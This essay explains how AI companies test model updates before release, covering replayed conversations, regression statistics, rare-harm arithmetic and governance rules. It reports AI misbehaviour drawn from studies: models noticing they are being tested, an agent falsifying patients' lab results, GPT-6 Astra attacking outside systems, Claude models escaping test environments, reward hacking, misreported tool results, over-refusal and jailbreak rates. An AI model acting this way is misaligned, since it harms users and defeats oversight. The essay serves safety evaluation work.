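Williams and colleagues gave complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was real or a test. It labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests. For conventional tests, including coding tasks and maths competitions, the figure was 98.9 to 100 percent. These tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests were with users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

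A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for thoughts about how people might grade or monitor it. These appeared in 0.12 percent of real conversations and 0.08 percent of simulated ones, but in 62 percent of tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. One reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggested that a model tends to mention being tested when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, which also happens in real use.

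The results for GPT-6 Astra are less reassuring. Its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original sessions. OpenAI points out that several models had produced the original sessions, which makes the comparison with them unreliable. When staff excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol.

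This answers the objection only if Astra's written reasoning shows when it suspects a test. That reasoning reveals less than Sol's did, so the true rate of test awareness may be higher than the measured one, as Transformer, an AI news site, argues. The fall in serious flags is probably real, but it's weaker evidence than the same fall would have been for GPT-5.2, which identified simulated conversations as tests no more often than real ones.

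### Using public conversations

Outsiders without access to ChatGPT's private conversations can instead replay WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Contributors got free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish what they wrote.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to forecast how often each model would misbehave. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, an error of 2.44 means a forecast of about 24 or about 4. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models misbehaved less in 64 percent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50 percent. An outside researcher could use WildChat to tell common problems from rare ones, but not to choose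 between two similar versions.

Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning, which may be the only sign that it knew a statement was false. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who tested a slightly different set of models, report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that hiding the reasoning mattered most for spotting when a model conceals its uncertainty.

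WildChat is much less useful for testing agents. About two-thirds of the conversations in Sheahan and Carroll's sample had only one or two user messages, and 3 percent were a single greeting. The errors were far larger for misbehaviour related to tools and long tasks. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often on WildChat as in real use, although people wrote those messages more than a year before the model existed.

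Public conversations also let anyone compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag misaligned replies. They compared the resulting ranking with results from Petri, a tool made by Anthropic. Petri invents long conversations, rather than replaying real ones, to draw out dangerous behaviour such as deceiving users or resisting oversight. Eleven models appeared in both sets of results, and the two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

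Such close agreement is surprising because the two tests are so different. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary behaviour may predict dangerous behaviour, or that both methods may mostly measure common faults, such as careless answers. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is weak evidence about dangerous behaviour. An OpenAI model acting as the judge may also favour other OpenAI models. Using a different judge hardly changed the order, but that judge was also from OpenAI.

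Williams and colleagues urge other companies to check their own forecasts in the same way. Outsiders can't fully do this for them, because only the company knows how often its models misbehave in private conversations.

### What a replay leaves out

In a replay, the champion wrote all the earlier replies and the candidate adds only one. If the candidate flatters people more than the champion does, the replay would show one flattering answer, but not a user who becomes surer of a bad plan over the next 20 messages. OpenAI tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but its estimates hardly improved. That may be because a single reply is enough to reveal most of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour it measured.

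Sycophancy, the fault in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, isn't one of the 20. The closest are reinforcing a user's delusions and encouraging emotional dependence on the model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 10.6 cases of encouraging dependence per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 32.1. A replay could have caught the GPT-4o fault because the flattery was visible in individual answers, but only if staff had written a grader for it or the audit had flagged it as misbehaviour.

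Users also change what they ask when a model improves. This effect was modest between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, where using old conversations caused an error of at most about 2.5. But both were chatbots with similar abilities, released about three months apart. If a new version could manage someone's bank account for the first time, no past conversation would include a request to do so. Rates of misbehaviour also often varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI changed its system prompts. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period, but now think that using only the most recent ones would work better.

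The grader's mistakes are easy to overlook because they can affect the forecast and the later check equally. Suppose 20 of every 100,000 replies contain harassment and the grader misses half of them. It would flag 10 per 100,000 both in the simulation and after release, so the forecast would look perfect even though it was half the real rate. To find such mistakes, people have to read a sample of the replies, including ones the grader passed. The problem will get worse if models reveal less in their reasoning, because the grader relies on that reasoning to detect several kinds of dishonesty.

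Replaying ordinary conversations is also a poor way to find very rare harms. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and continues to use red teaming and targeted tests for those. Few everyday conversations would give a model the opportunity for harm that GPT-6 Astra had in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute gave Astra difficult security challenges in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 attempts, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the rules forbade such attacks more clearly, it made them in 2 of 500 attempts. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so the institute can't be sure that Astra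 would do the same on real systems.

Privacy limits who can use the method and whose conversations it covers. The ChatGPT replay included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, and companies that use OpenAI's models in their own products. People may discuss different things in chats they choose not to share, so a low forecast for the included users may not hold for the rest.

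## Finding what got worse when the average improved

An update can raise a model's average score and still make it worse at tasks it used to handle well. Suppose a company gives the same 1,000 tasks to the old and new versions of a model. The old version gets 800 right and the new one gets 840.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 770 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 130 |

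The improvement of 40 tasks is the difference between 70 gains and 30 negative flips, which are tasks the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Together, these 100 tasks resemble a bank's swap set. The average would be 84 percent whichever subjects the negative flips fell in. If they are scattered over many subjects, few users will notice them, but if 25 of them are questions about drug doses, the update has caused a serious regression, meaning that the new version is worse at something the old one did acceptably.

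### Comparing versions on the same tasks

If the two versions had answered separate sets of 1,000 tasks, the improvement of four percentage points would have a 95 percent interval from 0.6 to 7.4. A paired comparison, which gives both versions the same tasks, narrows it to between 2.1 and 5.9. To get that precision with separate sets, the company would need about three times as many tasks.

Pairing helps because models of similar ability tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels out when the company subtracts one score from the other.

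*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a test that uses only the tasks on which the versions disagree. If the versions are equally accurate, each disagreement is like a coin toss. Out of 100 disagreements, 59 or more would then be negative flips less than 5 percent of the time, so the test can detect a net loss of 18 tasks in 1,000. But the test checks only whether the new version is worse on average. The update in the example would pass easily even if most of its negative flips were about drug doses, so someone still has to look at which tasks flipped.

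### Flips that happen by chance

A model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can solve a task once and fail it the next time. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of solving each of 100 tasks among the 1,000. Comparing two runs of that same model would show, on average, 16 negative flips and 16 gains on those tasks. About half of the 30 negative flips in the example could therefore be due to chance.

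The company can separate real changes from chance by running each task many times on each version. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, did this with two pairs of small models, asking each model 2,000 exam questions ten times each. Accuracy rose from 44.9 percent for Qwen 2.5 to 47.7 percent for Qwen 3. By Cacioli's measure, Qwen 3 was reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. It improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law. Llama 3.1 was also better than Llama 3 overall but worse in physics.

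For the Llama pair, Cacioli also asked each question once with the randomness turned off. This test flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them showed no reliable change over the repeated runs. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. A model whose success rate on a task falls from 90% to 60% may still solve it in a single run.

The count probably still includes some chance flips, even with repeated runs. Under Cacioli's stated threshold for the Llama pair, a change of two answers in ten counts as real. If a model has an even chance of solving a task, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least two correct answers about half the time, even if the model hasn't changed.

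By the formula used earlier for loans, detecting a fall in the success rate on a single task from 90 to 60 percent takes about 29 runs on each version. Retesting all 1,000 tasks would take 58,000 runs, but retesting only the 100 on which the versions disagreed would take 5,800. Retesting only those 100 misses tasks that got worse but had the same result on both versions in the first run. The company should also judge the 100 tasks on the new runs alone, because it chose them based on their first results.

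### Sending risky requests back to the old version

If a company could tell which requests the new version was likely to get wrong, it could send them to the old one. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for warning signs of such errors in six updates to small open models: Qwen 2 to 2.5, Qwen 2.5 to 3, Llama 2 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 and Gemma 1.1 to 2. They treated Llama 2 to 3 separately because the new model was so much stronger.

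In the other five updates, the new version failed 25 to 29 percent of the questions that the old version had got right on one broad multiple-choice exam, although average accuracy rose in four of the five. The most extreme case was Mistral on a set of maths problems, where accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points but the new version failed 248 of the 449 problems the old one had solved. Sheng and Lu ran each question only once, so some of these failures probably reflect luck, such as a correct guess by the old version.

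They tested several signals that a computer can calculate without knowing the right answer:

- **Confidence** is the probability a model gives to its own answer.
- **Logit margin** is the gap between the model's scores for its two favourite options.
- **Attention entropy** measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the text it has read.
- **KL divergence** measures how much the two versions' probabilities differ, either for the answer options or for each successive token.
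- **Likelihood drift** is how much more probable one version finds an answer than the other does.
- **Representation drift** is how far the model's internal representation of the same text has moved.

No signal was best on every type of task. The new version's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simple maths, while likelihood drift and token-level divergence helped most often on harder maths and code. Combining signals rarely did better than using the best one alone.

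On the broad exam, confidence seemed to predict regressions well among questions the old version had got right, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85. But a live system doesn't know which questions those are. Across all questions, the AUC was 0.59 to 0.63, probably because the new version is also unsure about many questions that both versions get wrong.

In three trials, Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10 percent of requests back to the old version. The table compares a signal based on both versions with the new version's confidence.

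| Update and task | Negative flips repaired, two-version signal | Negative flips repaired, confidence | Change in accuracy, two-version signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, simple maths | 12 of 45 | 18 of 45 | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, short programs | 8 of 26 | 4 of 26 | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, short programs | 5 of 17 | 0 of 17 | +1.8 points |

Choosing requests at random would have repaired about 10 percent of the flips, so the two-version signals did find risky requests. They added little accuracy because the old version also fails some requests that the new one would get right. In the example with 1,000 tasks, sending 100 back to the old version might repair 9 of the 30 negative flips, but if it also lost 9 of the 70 gains, accuracy wouldn't change.

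The one clear improvement was about three programs out of 164, and the researchers chose the signals after seeing the results. The signal used for Gemma also requires the old version to answer every request first, so a company would have to run both models all the time.

### Testing groups of related cases

A change in one case's result may be chance, and an average can hide a serious fault. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests groups of related cases. Its software uses the old version's results to group cases that an AI agent handled in a similar way and with mostly the same outcome, either success or failure.

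Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share of 500 real software problems solved from 71.4 to 76.8 percent, but results got worse in 7 of the 52 groups. A change to the instructions for an agent using a smaller model lowered the share solved from 56.4 to 50.6 percent, and results got worse in 28 of the 52 groups.

Muse and colleagues counted any rise in a group's failure rate as a regression. The groups in the Claude test had only 5 to 16 cases, so a single case failing by chance was enough to count as one. If the old version solved every case in a group, any random change can only make the new version look worse. The company would need to rerun a group that seems to have regressed several times before blaming the update.

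To save testing time, the method runs a few cases from each group on the new version, then ranks the groups by how likely they are to have got worse. For the Claude change, its ranking scored 46 percent higher than a random order with four cases per group, but only 14 percent higher with one. Running four cases from each of the 52 groups takes 208 tests, so the better ranking still requires about 40 percent of the full set.

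Developers who build products on someone else's model can instead choose groups by what would break their product. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) suggest a separate pass mark for each group, such as 95 percent for database code and 100 percent for output format. They ran 25 prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models, from Opus 3 to Opus 4.6, and checked the answers partly by hand.

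Code for logins and databases stayed fairly stable, but output for tasks involving JSON, a text format that programs read, changed more. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python. A person might easily fix either problem, but a program expecting an exact format would fail. The test was too small to show how common such changes are. The researchers also saw a database function from Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail one the next. They suspected an unannounced change to Anthropic's systems, but the failure could have been due to chance.

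A new version can be worse than the old one and still meet fixed pass marks. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, followed one marketing assistant through 38 test runs over four weeks, with 13 to 133 questions in each. A release had to meet minimum standards for completing tasks, remembering the conversation, speed, safety and citing sources. The system rejected two releases because only half of the answers that needed sources cited any.

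Those were the first two runs, so the study doesn't show the system catching a later decline. It also can't show how well the safety check works, because removing that check wouldn't have changed any decision. A release whose safety score fell from 100 to 96 percent would still pass the study's 95 percent mark, so a company should also compare each release with the previous one on the same questions.

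### Safety regressions between versions

New models aren't reliably safer than the ones they replace. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 40 tasks that pressured them to break rules to reach a target. In one task, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model changed the other 25 patients' laboratory results so that they would qualify.

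The researchers ran each task with two wordings and compared nine models with their predecessors. The rate of violations rose in four model families and fell in five. Only two of the increases, and none of the decreases, were too large to attribute to chance. Grok's rate rose from 40.0 percent in version 4.1 to 62.8 percent in version 4.20, and GPT's rose from 6.3 percent in version 5.1 to 21.2 percent in version 5.5. In three other families, violations became clearly less severe. AI judges scored every run without a human check, and the tasks were designed to tempt the agents, so these rates don't measure how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

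*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) used software to search for prompts that would get past the safeguards of Google's Gemma models. The attacks produced harmful answers 19.0 percent of the time with Gemma 2, 33.7 percent with Gemma 3 and 12.3 percent with Gemma 4. Each model had only three runs, and a second AI judge confirmed only 74 percent of the answers that the first had labelled harmful.

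Attacks developed against one generation of Gemma worked only 1.4 to 7.9 percent of the time on another, so regression tests that reuse old attacks can miss a new model's weaknesses. OpenAI runs such a test on GPT-6 Astra, checking that it resists jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that testers found in earlier periods. This can show that an old weakness has returned, but testers also have to look for new attacks, as OpenAI's do.

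A model can also score better on safety by refusing so much that it turns down harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. In *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), over-refusal rose from 6.62 percent with a small Llama 2 model to 8.61 percent with a small Llama 3.1 model, while harmful answers stayed below 0.12 percent. A company that measured only harmful answers would have missed this rise.

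Refusals can also fall. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused much less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more. To judge such a change, a company needs to test harmful and harmless requests separately and set a guardrail for each, so that gains on harmless requests don't hide losses on harmful ones. Suppose it tests 500 of each, and refusals fall from 490 to 480 on the harmful requests and from 60 to 20 on the harmless ones. The updated model has then helped with 40 more harmless requests and 10 more harmful ones.

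Honesty can get worse too. By OpenAI's figures, the rate of misreported or invented tool results roughly tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The best-known regression in sycophancy is still the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

Outside researchers may be unable to repeat a comparison because the company has withdrawn the old version. Google changed Gemini 2.5 Pro twice while researchers were designing the test in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), which measures how often models try to persuade people to accept harmful ideas. The rate differed clearly among the three versions. On some of the most extreme topics, such as committing physical violence, the last version's rate was about 50 percentage points lower than the earlier ones'.

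### How many conversations it takes to find a rare harm

If a harm occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *N* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. This chance reaches 95 percent when *N* is about 3/*p*. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, that is about 300,000 conversations.

Showing that an update has doubled the rate takes far more. The table uses the formula and settings from the loan tests.

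| Rate with the old version | Conversations for a 95% chance of one case | Conversations with each version to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.35 million |

In the last row, the company would expect about 24 cases with the old version and 47 with the new one. The grader it uses to find them will make some mistakes. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, it will add about 235 false cases to each count. The company would then be comparing about 259 flags with 282, and would need about 18 million conversations with each version to detect the difference reliably.

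Targeted tests need fewer conversations because they use situations where the harm is more likely. If a set of difficult prompts raises the rate of harm to 1 in 100, about 2,300 conversations with each version are enough to detect a doubling. But a change on difficult prompts may not match the change in everyday use, as OpenAI found with its Challenging Prompts test.

The same arithmetic limits what a perfect result can show. If *N* independent tests find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*N*. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in the 40 scenarios tested by Li and colleagues, but they calculate that its true failure rate on tasks of this kind could be up to 8.8 percent.

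OpenAI reports that in one test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorised target in 48 percent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but if the test had 100 cases, Astra's true rate could still be 3 percent. Six days after Astra's launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

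### Checking hundreds of measures at once

A company that looks for regressions in every subject, language and kind of harm may have 400 measures to check. Suppose 10 of them have got worse and the other 390 haven't changed. If each test has a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real decline, the company will flag about 8 of the 10 real regressions, along with about 20 measures that haven't changed.

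The Bonferroni correction nearly eliminates false alarms, but it cuts the chance of detecting each real regression from 80 to 12 percent, so the company would find about one of the ten. The Holm correction is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5 percent divided by 400, the next smallest with 5 percent divided by 399, and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. With 400 measures, this hardly improves detection. Muse and colleagues use Holm to compare their grouping method with others, but not to decide which groups got worse.

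Another option is to limit the share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the measures by p-value, which is the chance of seeing a decline at least that large if nothing had changed. To keep the expected share of false alarms to 10 percent, it compares the smallest p-value with a threshold of 10 percent × 1/400, the second smallest with 10 percent × 2/400, and so on. It then flags every measure up to the last one whose p-value is no higher than its threshold. If it flags 20 measures, about two are likely to be false alarms. That rate is often acceptable when an alarm only leads to a closer look.

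The company can also test in two stages. It first runs the uncorrected tests, then uses new cases to retest only the 28 or so measures that raised alarms. If it uses twice as many cases in the second stage, nearly 8 of the 10 real regressions will still show up, with only about one false alarm. The retest needs new cases because the old ones contain the chance results that caused the false alarms.

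If all 400 measures were guardrails, a harmless update with a 99 percent chance of passing each one independently would pass them all less than 2 percent of the time. The company therefore needs a short list of guardrails for the most serious harms, such as encouraging suicide. It should investigate any alarm on that list, without correcting for the number of measures tested. Like a bank's promotion rule, the list should be ready before the test starts.

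## Applying the method to frontier models

Champion and challenger testing in lending assumes that people agree on what counts as a bad outcome, that harm grows in proportion to the challenger's share of cases, that the bank can reverse its decision, that future applicants resemble past ones, and that the reviewers didn't build the model. These assumptions often hold for ordinary faults in updates to frontier models, such as wrong answers. For the most serious harms, the assumption about proportional harm fails, so giving the challenger only a small share of live cases doesn't provide the protection it gives a bank.

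### Which assumptions hold

Champion and challenger testing assumes an agreed outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. An AI company has something similar only for tasks where a computer can check the result, such as whether a program passes its tests. For those tasks, the company can run almost the same test as a bank and get results within hours. For advice, tone or honesty, it has to decide beforehand what counts as a bad answer and then rely on graders who make mistakes.

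For most faults, harm is roughly proportional to traffic. If an update gives bad tax advice to one user in 1,000, releasing it to 1 percent of users causes about 1 percent as much harm as a full release. The rare exceptions include the worst things a model could do.

A bank can't undo bad loans by rolling back the model that approved them, but it knows the most it can lose on each loan and bears most of that loss itself. When a frontier model gives harmful advice or damages someone's files, users and outsiders bear much of the harm, which has no set limit. A company that publishes a model's weights for download can't roll back the release at all, since anyone can keep a copy.

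Conversations with a model stay similar after a small update but change after one that adds an ability, and criminals may try to exploit that ability. Borrowers may also adapt to a new credit scorecard, but unlike a scorecard, a new model may have abilities that nobody tested.

Independent review of frontier models is technically possible. Banks have faced detailed expectations about such review since at least 2011, but AI companies have only recently begun to face similar ones.

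### Harms that a small share doesn't cap

Suppose a bank gives a challenger 1 percent of 10,000 new accounts. Even if all 100 borrowers defaulted, the bank would lose $190,000 at the earlier figure of $1,900 per bad account.

Suppose an update lets a person with no scientific training make a dangerous virus, and 100 of a company's 500 million users would try. If the company first tests the update on a random 1 percent of users, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of the 100 gets it. If only ten people would try, the chance is about 10 percent. The small trial lowers the chance of a disaster but not its size, because one person with the virus could do as much damage during the trial as after a full release.

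Random assignment is also easy to get around. If a hash of the account number gives 1 percent of accounts the new version, someone who opens 300 accounts has a 95 percent chance of getting it on at least one. The company could require proof of identity, but it would then be relying on that check, rather than the live split, to limit access.

The test also cannot rely on the model to refuse harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it had tested. Some safeguards were much harder to break than others. Of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort as the other.

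A small trial is also unlikely to reveal this kind of danger. If ten people would misuse the model, there is about a 90 percent chance that none of them is in the 1 percent trial. The company would see a week without incidents, then release the model to all ten. By contrast, a small trial of a bad scorecard produces the same kind of defaults as a full release, but fewer of them.

The number of accidents AI agents cause may be proportional to their traffic, but the damage from each accident is not. An agent working for a single user could delete a hospital's records or insert malicious code into widely used software, where it would reach people who had never used the model.

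The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists several features that can make a risk more serious, including harm that a few people can set off, harm that is hard or impossible to reverse, and harm that spreads faster than anyone can respond.

### Limits to meet before anyone uses the model

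For risks like these, a company needs absolute limits, which the new version must meet however it compares with the old one. Non-inferiority isn't enough, because the old version may already be close to the limit. A superiority test can even favor a more dangerous model, since getting better at biology may both raise a model's score on the main measure and make it more dangerous.

Under the EU code, companies define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They then add a safety margin, because testers may have missed some of what the model can do and safeguards may fail. Suppose a company decides that a model needs extra safeguards before release if it can solve 50 percent of a set of laboratory problems, and lowers the limit to 40 percent as a margin. The new version solves 35 of 100 problems. The 95 percent interval extends to about 44 percent,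 so the company can't be confident that the model is below the limit. If the model solved 35 percent of 400 problems instead, the interval would end just below 40 percent, and the model would pass.

These limits must apply before the company's own staff use the model, and the company must also contain the tests themselves. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. In October 2026, a US State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model in testing had submitted visa applications (Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026). The White House's AI task force then told companies to report such incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force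 starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

All these effects came from testing, so withholding user traffic from the model wouldn't have prevented them. The EU code therefore covers development and a company's own use as well as sales. California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

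### The argument over learning from real use

OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment". It releases successive models and uses what it learns from each release to improve the next. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, argued in 2023 that this is the best way to introduce increasingly powerful AI carefully, because gradual change gives people and governments time to adapt. OpenAI has also argued that laboratory tests can't predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model.

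Two cases support the last point. OpenAI's tests of the April 2025 GPT-4o update missed the model's flattery, which became clear within days of release. A fault in Claude Code appeared only after an hour's break.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of plans to build highly capable AI, argued in 2022 that people can't learn from a failure that kills them, so developers have to get a model's behaviour right on the first try once it is powerful enough to cause such a failure. He also expects that some of the most important problems won't appear in weaker models, so earlier releases may give false reassurance.

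The two sides disagree mainly about whether smaller failures will come first and teach developers enough. The testing incidents are evidence that some do come first, since models did things they weren't permitted to do and people noticed before anything terrible happened. But this doesn't answer Yudkowsky's argument, because a more capable model might behave well in small trials and badly when it could do more damage. Altman accepted in 2023 that the balance could shift against continuous deployment, for example if releases gave too much help to malicious people, and said OpenAI would then change its plans significantly. So a company that favours learning from releases still needs to decide in advance which dangers rule out a release.

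The arithmetic of small trials supports using both approaches, for different harms. Real use is a good way to find faults that are common and not too serious, but a bad way to find out whether a model could help one of the ten people in the earlier example. The EU code combines the approaches by listing gradually expanding access as one possible safeguard, but companies must first judge the remaining risk acceptable.

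### When a changed model needs a new assessment

Banks write down in advance which changes to a model count as material. AI companies have similar rules in their safety frameworks. These frameworks generally set capability thresholds and describe the tests and safeguards that go with them, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the versions of AI companies' frameworks in use in November 2025. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered new frontier models and major changes in how it offered existing ones, such as important new features. Smaller updates needed a full assessment only if they brought an unexpectedly large gain in ability. Anthropic's May 2025 framework required a full assessment when automated tests showed that a model was notably more capable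 than the last fully assessed model, or when six months of further training and other improvements had built up. The six-month rule, like the British bank supervisors' approach, was a way to catch small changes that add up. Anthropic has since changed its framework.

The EU code has a broader trigger, requiring a company to reassess a model if it has reason to think its earlier case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Such reasons include further training, access to new tools, more computing power for each answer, or a new use. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the full reassessment before customers get the new version. It must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

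Some updates qualify for lighter treatment if they are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new version to cause serious harm. The new version must score no higher than the reference model on basic capability tests, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't raise the risk. There must be no other known reason to expect more risk. This resembles a non-inferiority test, except that a higher score counts against the challenger. The reference model must itself have passed a full assessment or have been on sale before the code came out in July 2025. This last requirement makes it harder for a company to release a long series of slightly riskier models without a full assessment.

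SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes later training, so updates can push a model past the threshold. The law does not cover models trained with less computing power, even very capable ones. A developer must publish a report on a new or "substantially modified" covered model before or when releasing it. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to need a report. A bank supervisor also lets each bank define a material change, but can then examine whether the definition makes sense.

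Few of these rules would clearly apply to an update like GPT-4o's, which changed the model's manner more than its abilities. The 2025 company frameworks mostly concerned dangerous capabilities. The EU code does count a change in a model's tendencies, and it lists public mental health among its examples of risks companies should consider. But the four risks companies must always assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, and flattery fits the last of these only loosely.

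According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A model that flatters its users could harm far more people without meeting this definition, because the harm would be spread across separate conversations. Under the PRA's approach, a change that affected every customer could count as material for that reason alone.

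### Outside auditors and independent validators

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. They agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. In December they set dates. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form the team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. Each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report.

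Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. None of the five deadlines depends on the release of a particular model, so a company could meet them all and still launch an update that no outsider had examined.

The table compares this accord with the other rules.

| | Who reviews | What they examine | Who decides |
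|---|---|---|---|
| British bank supervisors | Validators who didn't build the model | The model and how the bank uses it | A committee or person the bank has named |
| EU code | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | The model | The company, using limits it set in advance |
| SB 53 | Any third parties the developer uses | Catastrophic risks and safeguards | The developer |
| White House accord | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | Whether the company's controls work | The company |

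The accord's auditors are closer to a bank's internal auditors than to its validators, because they assess the company's controls rather than a particular model. A company could combine both kinds of review by asking its auditor to choose a few updates each year and review the evidence for releasing them.

The EU code comes closer to independent validation. Outside evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company. For most risks, they and the company's own testers should have at least 20 business days for testing. The company can go without outside evaluators if the model qualifies as similarly safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The company must also assign at least one senior executive who isn't in charge of research or products to monitor these risks.

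A senior executive who decides whether to release a model may not be independent. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer made the final decision on whether safeguards were sufficient, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). A chief executive can stop a launch but is also responsible for the revenue it would bring.

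US law does little to change this. Early proposals in California would have required outside audits, but the final law doesn't, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. In June 2026, the White House created a voluntary 30-day government review for models with strong hacking abilities. The government can't use it to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

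The American bank guidance isn't enforceable either, but supervisors can act against an unsafe bank. The accord gives no one similar power over AI companies. In Europe, the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### An illustrative release rule

The following rule is an invented example that no company or regulator has adopted. It combines a bank's method with absolute limits, and its numbers are illustrative. It applies to a chat and agent model with 500 million users and covers any change that could affect the model's answers, including changes to prompts and serving software.

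1. Absolute limits. Testers first run the new version without internet access. If it scores above the company's limit on tests of dangerous abilities with its safeguards removed, outside experts must fail to break the safeguards in 200 hours of trying. Agents must also complete 3,000 simulated tasks without once acting beyond their permission. Staff can't use the new version until it passes.
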